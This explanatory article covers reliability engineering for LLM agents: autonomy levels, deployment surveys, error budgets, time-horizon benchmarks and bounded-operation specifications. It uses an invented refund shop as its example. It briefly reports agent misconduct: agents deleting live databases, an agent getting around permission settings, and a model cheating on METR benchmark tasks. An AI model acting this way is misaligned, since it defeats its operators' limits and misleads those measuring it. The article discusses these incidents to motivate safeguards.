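# Reliability engineering for LLM agents: widening autonomy while keeping errors rare

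## How much deployed agents are allowed to do, and why

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task in many small steps. It reads the request, uses other software to look things up or make changes, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or gets stuck. Companies use agents to write code, process insurance claims, answer customers and find the causes of computer outages. Reliability engineering, a much older discipline, is the work of making machines and software fail rarely and measuring how often they fail.

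So far, companies have kept their agents reliable mainly by giving them short tasks and few tools, and by having a person review the result before it is used. This works, but the reviewer's time offsets a good part of the saving. There is no settled engineering method for removing the reviewer while keeping errors as rare as one task in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand where mistakes are expensive.

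### The loop, the harness and the tool call

The word "agent" has no agreed definition, which makes statistics about agents hard to interpret. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system with a loop, which an engineer can check by reading the code. In the loop, the model plans a next move, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and plans again. A program that only sends one prompt to a model and prints the answer is not an agent under this definition.

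The model only produces text. The harness is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, stores what has happened so far and turns the model's output into action. A tool call is a request in that output to outside software, such as to read a record or issue a payment.

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent handles refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness gives the model the message, the shop's instructions and a list of four tools. The model first calls a tool to read the order; the harness runs the call and returns the record, which shows a $40 kettle delivered three days ago. The second call fetches the refund policy, the third refunds the $40, and the fourth emails the customer a confirmation. The model then reports that it has finished, and the harness stops the loop.

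Two of those calls only read data, but the other two move money and send an email, neither of which the shop can easily undo. All four pass through the harness, which can run a call, refuse it, or hold it until a clerk approves it. Holding a call puts a human in the loop, which means a person must approve or check the agent's work before it takes effect.

### Reliability and its nines

Reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition comes from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adopts it in a study of agents at work in companies. Under this definition, anyone who quotes a reliability figure has to say what counts as a failure, over what period, and under what conditions. For an agent, the natural period is usually one task.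 If the invented refund agent has a reliability of 99.9%, it handles on average 999 of every 1,000 requests without failure, provided the requests resemble the ones used to calculate the figure. The figure is out of date once the agent gets a new tool or a new group of customers.

Engineers abbreviate such rates as nines, after the digits in the percentage.

| Success rate | Name | Failures per million tasks | Invented refund agent at 1,000 requests a day |
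|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | one nine | 100,000 | 100 failures a day |
| 99% | two nines | 10,000 | 10 a day |
| 99.9% | three nines | 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 99.99% | four nines | 100 | 1 every 10 days |
| 99.999% | five nines | 10 | 1 every 100 days |

A demonstration often won't reveal the difference between two nines of reliability (99%) and five (99.999%). Even at two nines, fifty trial requests would more likely than not all succeed.

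Longer tasks are more likely to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, steps fail independently, and one wrong step spoils the task, the agent will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a fifty-step task about 61% of the time. This estimate is crude because real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, but it explains much of the appeal of short tasks.

None of the 20 development teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed applied a measure such as five nines to its agents. The teams instead checked whether the answers were correct and good. That is sensible when a person will read every answer, but much less useful to a company that wants to stop reading them.

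### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and traces the idea of such levels to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely, and to the car industry's levels of self-driving.

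| Level | The user's role | Who does what | The invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A clerk handles the case and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | Clerk and agent share a case, and the clerk edits the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk whether the damage looks genuine |
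| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it cannot go on or needs a sign-off | The agent settles the case and the clerk approves the payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user has a log and an off-switch | The agent pays, and the clerk can only watch or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same. At level 1, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent picks the sources, downloads data, writes the analysis and delivers a finished report. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtle. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent has already chosen a bulleted format and asks only for approval.

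Because only the user's role changes in the example, the authors conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy by making it consult the user before every action, and a mediocre agent can run at a high level if its job is simple and well defined. The authors also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent is able to do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and little agency. This distinction is useful to a company deciding how far to trust an agent, because it can adjust the two separately.

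The scale is coarse, though. A refund agent that needs a clerk's approval for every payment is at level 4, and so is one that needs it only above $500, although the second may do fifty times as much unsupervised. A level also doesn't guarantee that the person is paying attention. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, because users who approve requests all day stop reading them.

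### What companies permitted in 2025

The best evidence on actual practice is a study by Pan and colleagues, published in its final version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their online survey, which ran from late July to late October 2025, received 306 valid responses. The figures below come from the 86 responses that described systems in production or in a pilot with real users. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and 6 in final pilots, in businesses from insurance to chemistry. Survey respondents could skip any question, so each figure is based on a different, smaller number of answers.

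The study's best-known figure is that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. It comes from 60 people who reported how many steps, meaning single model calls or tool uses, their agent takes within a subtask before it needs human input. The answer was one to four steps for 47% of the systems, five to ten for 22%, and tens of steps for 17%, while 7% had no explicit limit. With 60 answers, sampling error alone means the true share running at most ten steps could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%. The sample was also not random. The researchers recruited through Berkeley events, professional networks and social media, and they say the design favours successful deployments.

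Systems still in development tended to run for more steps than deployed ones. Teams may reduce the number of steps they allow before deployment, or agents allowed to run for many steps may seldom be deployed. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations.

In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams used a fixed workflow, in which developers set the order of the stages in advance. One insurance agent always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can make some decisions within each stage, such as deciding that a case needs a person, but it cannot skip or reorder the stages. Under a strict definition, several of these systems might count as workflows that contain a model rather than as agents, but Pan and colleagues let respondents decide what an agent was. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration,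 and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks on the output.

Of the 31 people who answered the paper's question about evaluation methods, 74% ticked human evaluation, making it the most common method, ahead of a second language model acting as judge (52%), fixed rules (42%) and comparison with reference sources (39%). The paper's abstract describes this as 74% of deployed agents depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick every method they used, so their answers do not show that it was the main one in each case. The answers also cover both experts testing an agent during development and people checking its output in daily use.

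In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also kept human review. Typically, the judge scores each final answer. Answers that score above a set threshold go through, and the rest go to an expert. Experts also check a fixed share, such as 5%, of the answers the judge was confident about.

### Four ways to limit an agent, and what they guard against

Capping the number of steps limits how long an agent can go wrong. Teams also limit what it can change. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access to live systems. One of these agents investigates outages, writes up the bug and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Read-only access prevents accidents like those in which agents with write access deleted live databases.

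Three teams used a sandbox, an environment cut off from the live system. A code-migration agent, for example, rewrites and tests software in a mirrored copy, and its changes reach the real code only after verification. Another team built wrapper interfaces around its production tools. The agent can call only the wrappers, not the tools themselves, so the team decides which functions are available to the agent.

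The fourth method, mirrored permissions, gives the agent the same access rights as the employee it works for. The one team that tried it reported continuing trouble because the agent could get around the settings where tools and documents had conflicting fine-grained permissions.

Companies also choose whom the agent serves. Among 67 survey responses, 52% of deployed systems mainly served the company's own employees and 40% mainly served outside customers. Employees can often spot a wrong answer, and the damage stays inside the company.

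The interviews point to three reasons for this caution. One is that agents can behave differently each time they run. Three teams tried to test their agents like ordinary software, by rerunning old cases and comparing the results with the expected ones, but had not found a way to do it well. The developers also said they limit the number of steps because an agent's planning is unpredictable, the problems are complex, and long runs take time.

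Teams also lack known right answers to test against. Regulated fields such as insurance underwriting have little public data, so teams write their test cases by hand with experts. One team took months to write about 40 scenarios and another six months to reach roughly 100. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no such test set and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests.

A company that wants to remove its reviewers should worry most about errors that go unnoticed, and many do. Bad code fails to compile or fails its tests within minutes, but a bad decision by an agent handling insurance approvals is discovered only after it has caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval. By then the agent may have repeated it many times.

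All of these limits move the difficulty to where it is easier to handle. Pan and colleagues observe that with read-only access or a sandbox, a team no longer has to ensure that every action is right and can instead check that the final output is good enough. That explains how agents could reach production even though the same developers named reliability as their greatest difficulty. Because these deployments succeeded with limits and a reviewer in place, their success is weak evidence of how the agents would perform without them.

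The first version of the paper posed the resulting problem as an open question: "how can future agents expand autonomy while maintaining production-level reliability?" According to that version, there was no established way to relax the constraints step by step. It also said the field lacked evaluations of reliability, in the five-nines sense, at different levels of autonomy, and engineering methods for specifying and verifying bounded operations (tasks with written limits). The later version gives more weight to human review as a lasting design principle.

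The interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 among the models they used. Those were the leading models in 2025 but are well behind today's, so the ten-step figure may understate what companies permit now.

### Could agents already do more?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of use, whereas Pan and colleagues relied on questionnaires. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

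The findings match the 2025 survey, but each number has limitations. Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of involvement as upper bounds. The estimates may also miss reviews that customers carry out where Anthropic cannot see them. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and the sample counts every edit.

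That last point matters most for the 0.8%, which is a share of calls, while companies care about tasks. The hypothetical refund agent makes four calls per request. Two of them, paying out money and sending an email, are hard to undo, and every successful refund includes both. A low share of irreversible calls across all traffic is therefore no reassurance to the owner of an agent built to carry out such actions.

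Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The first piece of evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its median turn, the stretch of work between one stop and the next, lasts about 45 seconds, but its longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out. If capability had been limiting turn length, each new model should have produced a jump, so Anthropic infers that the limit was instead users' trust, the ambition of their tasks, or the product itself.

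Its second piece of evidence is that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. For comparison, the company cites an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

The smooth rise in turn length suggests that users had been stopping the agent earlier than they needed to, although the longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. But a long turn isn't necessarily a correct one. The internal results come from software engineers at the company that built the tool, with Claude judging success. METR's five hours is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR measures the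 difficulty of a task and Claude Code's turn length measures elapsed time. For reliability engineering, the larger obstacle is the 50% success rate, which falls below the first row of the table of nines.

So the overhang is plausible when a programmer works alongside the agent, runs the tests and throws away bad results. These data don't show whether there is also an overhang for an agent that works unattended and must fail no more than once in a thousand tasks.

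Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This works for programmers because code is easy to test before release, but an agent handling refunds may have sent the money before anyone steps in.

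Use has kept growing since. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and reported that the average user spent 20 hours a week with the tool. This figure doesn't measure how closely users watch the agent.

### Second thoughts in 2026

By mid-2026 companies had many more agents but used them in much the same ways. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found two dominant patterns. Internal agents help staff with code, research or scheduling, and a person or a program checks their output. Customer-facing agents do narrow jobs under strict guardrails, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook, and refuse when they find no relevant source. The researchers were not yet sure what a flexible, highly autonomous agent would be good for in customer-facing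 work.

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat suggests that some companies have even pulled back. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the August results, from 140 respondents. The question was whether agents could put new code or system changes into production after automated tests alone, with no human review. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it within a year. The combined share was 56%, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

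A 19-point fall in a month is large, and part of it may reflect who answered. Both samples were self-selected from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and they were separate groups of people. The August sample had more final decision-makers on AI purchases, though the share fell even more among them, from 88% to 61%. An earlier wave of the research, which Machine Learning Times republished, put the share at about two-thirds. The figure is a poor guide to the whole market because it moved from two-thirds to three-quarters to just over half. It is safer to say that companies are divided, and that far fewer permit unreviewed changes today than say they want to.

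They have reason to hesitate. Of the August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or other LLM feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Plumb gives no count of releases, so we can't calculate a failure rate from this, and a company that ships hundreds of features will sooner or later have one go wrong. Many also lack the means to notice failures. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, and 56% cannot measure the quality of what the agents produce.

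## Setting the target: which failures count and how rare they must be

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions, and evidence from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. The conditions, which they call the operating envelope, are the users, inputs and tools that the claim covers. A company that swaps the model, rewrites the prompt or adds a tool has to record the change and retest whatever it affects.

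Setting targets for the invented refund agent requires more figures. Suppose the shop has grown and now receives 100,000 refund requests a month. The cracked kettle case took four tool calls, but the average is 12 because many cases also involve photographs, courier records and earlier claims. A clerk's review costs $2, so reviewing every request would cost $200,000 a month. A wrong refund loses the shop $50 on average. The envelope covers requests in English about orders of up to $500 from the past 90 days, with a fixed list of tools and one named version of the model. Anything outside it goes to a clerk.

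### What counts as a failure

Paying a damage claim for a kettle that arrived intact is clearly a failure. Refusing a claim for a kettle that was cracked is also a failure, although it saves the shop money and may never appear in its accounts.

Pan, Hong and Xie want the definition to cover how the agent worked as well as the result, including unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They even count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This is hard to apply because, as they warn, a model can write a fluent justification after the fact. The shop can enforce a simpler version from its logs by counting any payment the agent makes before reading the order as a failure, even if the amount is right.

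They count it as a success when an agent escalates, meaning it notices that it lacks the information to decide and hands the case to a person. This is sensible, but an agent that escalated every case would have a perfect record and save nothing, so the shop needs a separate limit on escalations. Escalating 5% of requests would cost it $10,000 a month in reviews.

Some failures have no single cause. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Every part could pass when tested alone, so the definition has to apply to the whole system, including the people in it.

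A count of failures also needs a denominator. The same paper reanalyses 479 "disengagements", cases of a car leaving autonomous mode, from self-driving tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, compared with 58 for Zoox, but Zoox had the highest rate of the four companies, 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. Disengagements are also only a proxy for danger, since they leave out hazardous driving in which nobody took over. A shop that counted clerks' corrections as its failures would likewise miss every wrong refund that a clerk didn't correct.

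### Severity first, then rates

Pan, Hong and Xie express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity when it happens. Most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a single combined rate hides the catastrophic ones. The refund shop sorts its failures into classes before it sets any target rates.

| Class (all invented) | Example | Most the shop will accept | Rate per request |
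|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A confusing email that the customer has to query | 1,000 a month | 1 in 100 |
| Ordinary | A wrong payout, costing $50 on average | 10 a month | 1 in 10,000 |
| Severe | A fault that refunds thousands of orders, or an email that exposes other customers' records | 1 in ten years | About 8 in 100 million |

The last rate comes from the shop's volume of 12 million requests in ten years, since one in 12 million is about 8 in 100 million. If a severe event costs $1 million, then even at that rate severe events cost the shop an average of $8,300 a month, compared with $500 for the ten wrong payouts. If the shop had set a single target of 1 in 10,000 for all kinds of failure, it could have had ten severe events a month and still met the target.

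The target for ordinary errors is harder to justify on cost. A $2 review that catches every $50 mistake pays for itself only if the agent is wrong more than 4% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, wrong payouts would cost $50,000 a month, a quarter of what the reviews cost. The shop still has reason to be stricter, because the $50 average assumes isolated mistakes, and a customer who finds wording that produces an undeserved refund can use it again and post it online. But the target of ten a month is the managers' judgment of how much error to tolerate and can't be calculated from a formula.

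Older safety standards also require lower failure rates where the harm is greater. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that operates at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 permits between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, while level 4 permits between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the limits are in dangerous failures per hour, from 1 in 100,000 hours at the most lenient end of level 1 to 1 in a billion at the strictest end of level 4. Aviation guidance for large passenger aircraft similarly requires a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, while one that significantly adds to the crew's workload need only be rarer than one in 100,000.

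The refund agent handles about 137 requests an hour, so the hourly scale is the right one, and on that scale its 1 in 10,000 does not qualify for level 4. Ten wrong payouts a month is one every 73 hours. Even one severe event in ten years, or about 1.1 per 100,000 hours, is slightly too frequent for level 1. The standard covers injuries, so a shop has no duty to meet it, but the comparison shows how much a target depends on its unit.

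The standards' numbers apply mainly to random hardware faults. For software, the standards in both fields instead prescribe development and checking practices that get stricter as the possible harm grows, because a software bug is a design error that causes a failure every time its conditions arise. LLM agents' mistakes fit neither category well. They vary from run to run, as hardware faults do, but they also come from weaknesses shared by every copy of the model.

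### Error budgets

In site reliability engineering, Google's method for running large online services, a service's reliability target sets its error budget, the amount of failure it is allowed. A service that aims to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. While some of the budget remains, developers can release changes that might cause failures. Once they have used it up, they stop adding features and work on reliability.

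The refund agent's budget is ten wrong payouts a month. If the shop releases a new prompt on the 3rd and finds seven wrong payouts by the 10th, it should put off the next change, and perhaps have clerks approve payments again for a while. Errors nobody has found also count against the budget. A shop that audits a random 5% of payouts and finds one mistake should assume there were about twenty.

When an error budget is small, chance strongly affects whether an agent stays within it. If the agent's true error rate is 1 in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it will make more than ten wrong payouts in about 42% of months. An agent that averages five a month will exceed ten in only about one month in seventy. To avoid frequent false alarms, the shop therefore needs an agent whose true error rate is well below the target.

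This method doesn't work for severe events. Their budget is 0.008 events a month, so a single event uses up ten years of it. The shop would do better to investigate near misses, such as a runaway series of refunds that the harness stopped after the third payment. It also can't confirm such a low rate by counting, because it would need tens of millions of requests without a severe failure.

### Twelve calls in a row

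The ordinary target of 1 in 10,000 applies to a whole request, but the agent makes 12 tool calls to complete one. If calls again fail independently and nothing repairs a mistake, a 99.9% success rate per call gives a success rate of 0.999^12, or 98.8%, per request. About 1,200 requests a month would fail, 120 times the target.

The success rate each call needs is the twelfth root of the overall target. For a 99.99% target, that is about 99.9992%, or one failure in 120,000 calls. When failure rates are small, dividing the permitted failure rate by the number of steps gives nearly the same result.

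Detection reduces the number of errors that do damage. Suppose each call still goes wrong 0.1% of the time, but a check in the harness catches 90% of wrong calls before they take effect. The agent then tries once more, and if the check rejects the second attempt too, the case goes to a clerk. An error does damage only when the check misses it, which happens in about one call in 10,000. For a task of 12 calls, the residual error rate (the share of tasks whose errors get past every check and take effect) is about 0.12%, or 120 requests a month. To bring that down to ten a month, the check would have to catch about 99.2% of wrong calls.

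The retry barely affects that figure, but it cuts the number of rejected calls that go to clerks from about 1,080 a month to about one. That holds only if the second attempt is as unlikely to fail as the first. If the agent repeated its mistake half the time, almost 500 calls a month would still go to clerks. A retry is safe only if the rejected call never ran, because repeating a payment that went through pays the customer twice.

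This multiplication assumes that failures are independent, and the effect of dropping that assumption depends on how the steps are arranged. In a chain of calls, dependence can lower the overall failure rate. If each of the 12 calls fails on 0.1% of requests, and all 12 fail on the same muddled requests, only 0.1% of requests fail instead of 1.2%. The true figure must lie between the two, so multiplication gives nearly the worst case.

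Checks and second attempts are less effective when failures are dependent. If the checker uses the same model as the agent and misreads the same receipt, it will miss the agent's error, however accurate it is on average. This is a common-cause failure, in which copies or checkers fail together because they share a weakness. Pan, Hong and Xie advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. The shop should use the multiplication for planning and measure its actual failure rate on whole requests.

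### How long a task an agent can finish

For a shop choosing a model, the closest thing to a failure rate on a public benchmark is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks while being timed and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve of success against human time and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

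OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR scores that LessWrong user tdo (2025) posted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, and retries would help only with the mixed third.

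Horizons have since become too long for the test to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that the February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the other 26 durations (METR, 2026).

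The definition of failure matters here too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if runs in which it cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, but the trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness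 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the treatment of human times in METR's data changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Figures from real work are much lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on that work, not a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with what METR's chart would predict for the same models, and finds the predictions 33 and 41 times too long. By Faisal's account, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. The exact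 ratios deserve little weight, because the predictions are Naam's extrapolations from a broader benchmark index, not METR measurements. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria a program can check, and most office work is messier.

### From 50% to 99.99%

The refund shop needs to know the length of task an agent can complete 9,999 times in 10,000, and even a perfectly measured 50% horizon does not give that length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to estimate it from the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has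 a 50% chance of getting through each day.

Under this constant hazard, the horizon for success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 99%, the multiplier is about 1/70, and each additional nine divides the horizon by ten. A 50% horizon of 16 hours, the upper limit of METR's older suite, becomes 14 minutes at 99% and 8 seconds at 99.99%.

METR's own curve is steeper. It has the form log(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂(t), where t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6. That would make 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which matches METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A constant hazard predicts about a third. GPT-5's ratio was 0.18, which is closer to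 METR's curve. This is weak evidence, though, because METR reads both horizons off that curve.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his earlier assumption of a constant hazard rate and accepted a new fit of METR's data. The fit adds a second parameter, k, which allows the risk of failure to change during a task. A k of 1 means constant risk, and a lower k means that failures are more concentrated near the start. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means better results on very long tasks and worse results on very short ones.

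| Success rate | Constant hazard (Ord, 2025) | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Declining hazard, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The three columns are fairly close at 80% but far apart at 99.99%. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the declining hazard, but Ord finds the declining hazard more plausible before considering the data and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, since no agent could score above 99% if 1% of the tasks were impossible.

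All three formulas also assume that tasks get steadily easier for AI as they get shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, though it rises fairly steadily elsewhere. An agent may therefore be hardly more reliable on each three-minute piece of a half-hour task than on the whole task. Two of the table's three estimates for 99% fall within this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small error in the success rate makes a large difference to the horizon.

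Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to settle a refund and that curves from software tasks apply to refunds. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then fail on about 360 requests a month under a constant hazard, 1,000 under METR's curve and 3,000 under the declining hazard. The hypothetical shop's target is ten. Refunds may be easier than programming tasks that take a person the same time, so the shop has to measure its own agent on its own requests rather than plan around these numbers.

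In all three formulas, though, each extra nine of reliability multiplies the required 50% horizon by a fixed factor: 10 under a constant hazard, about 14 under METR's curve and about 46 under the declining hazard. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, adding a nine at a fixed task length would take roughly 12, 14 or 20 months, respectively. Ord estimated two years in 2025, when the doubling time was seven months.

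Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team for five years, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. This is an opinion based on experience, not a measurement. Going from three nines to four would save the refund shop $4,500 a month in wrong payouts. If Karpathy is right, going from four to five would take the same effort and save only $450 a month. Improving the model until severe events were rare enough would require about seven nines, whereas a few lines of code in the harness can refuse every payment above $500.

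## Specifying a bounded operation

Software can enforce a payment limit by comparing two numbers, but it can't check "Handle refunds fairly" that way, and most of what the shop wants from its agent is closer to the refund instruction. For the agent to handle ordinary cases without the clerk, the shop has to rewrite the job as a bounded operation, with written limits on everything from the inputs to the acceptable results.

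Much of the vocabulary comes from Design by Contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s as a method for writing software. For each piece of a program, the programmer writes down what must be true before it runs (preconditions), after it runs (postconditions) and throughout (invariants). *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts the method to agents, with one contract for each consequential decision and one accountable owner for each contract. Settling a refund and changing a delivery address would be separate operations, even if the same agent did both.

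### The parts, in order

Admissible inputs define which requests the agent may take on. The shop can copy most of them from its operating envelope. Code can read a price and a date from the order record, but it takes a language model to recognise that a rambling message asks for a refund, and that the refund is for one order rather than three.

Before the agent acts, two preconditions must hold: the shop has verified the customer's identity, and the agent has the records it needs. Missing records are a common source of errors. Song distinguishes four results of a lookup: a value, a search that worked but found nothing, a search that failed, and a value that is out of date. Song wrote a small program, with no language model in it, that allocates 600 kW of power demand between two data centres. One had 400 kW to spare and the other's record was missing. A common coding shortcut turned the missing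 record into zero, so the program reported a 200 kW shortage that nobody had verified. In the shop, the same shortcut would turn a timed-out search for earlier refunds into "no earlier refunds", and the agent would pay twice. Even a successful search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no refund was made if the table leaves out refunds issued by clerks.

A list of permitted tools also needs to limit the arguments the agent can pass to them. An agent that can call the refund tool with any card number can send money to a stranger. A safer specification lets it refund only the card that paid for the order.

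Invariants apply to the state of the shop's records, whoever changed them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines a whole contract this way, as the set of system states that comply, and treats any state outside the set as a breach. If the agent and a clerk each refund the same $40 kettle, each payment may look correct on its own, but the order record will show $80 refunded on a $40 purchase.

Limits on amount and rate keep a fault from growing. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system of four agents in late 2025. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. The team had set no budget or stopping condition, and nobody was watching the cost. In Ye and Tan's framework, the task ends as soon as the agent exhausts any one of its budgets, such as time, money or tool calls.

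The specification should define the required result as a set of acceptable outcomes, since two good refund emails rarely match word for word. It also shouldn't matter whether the agent read the courier record before or after the photos. Stopping conditions end the work when the agent succeeds, reaches a limit, or gets stuck.

Escalation rules determine who takes over. Song separates three outcomes that teams often combine: the agent can withhold a conclusion because evidence is missing, send the decision to an accountable person, or ask the customer to clarify an ambiguity. A team that logs all three as "not resolved" can't tell whether it has a data problem, a risk problem or unclear customer requests.

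### The refund specification

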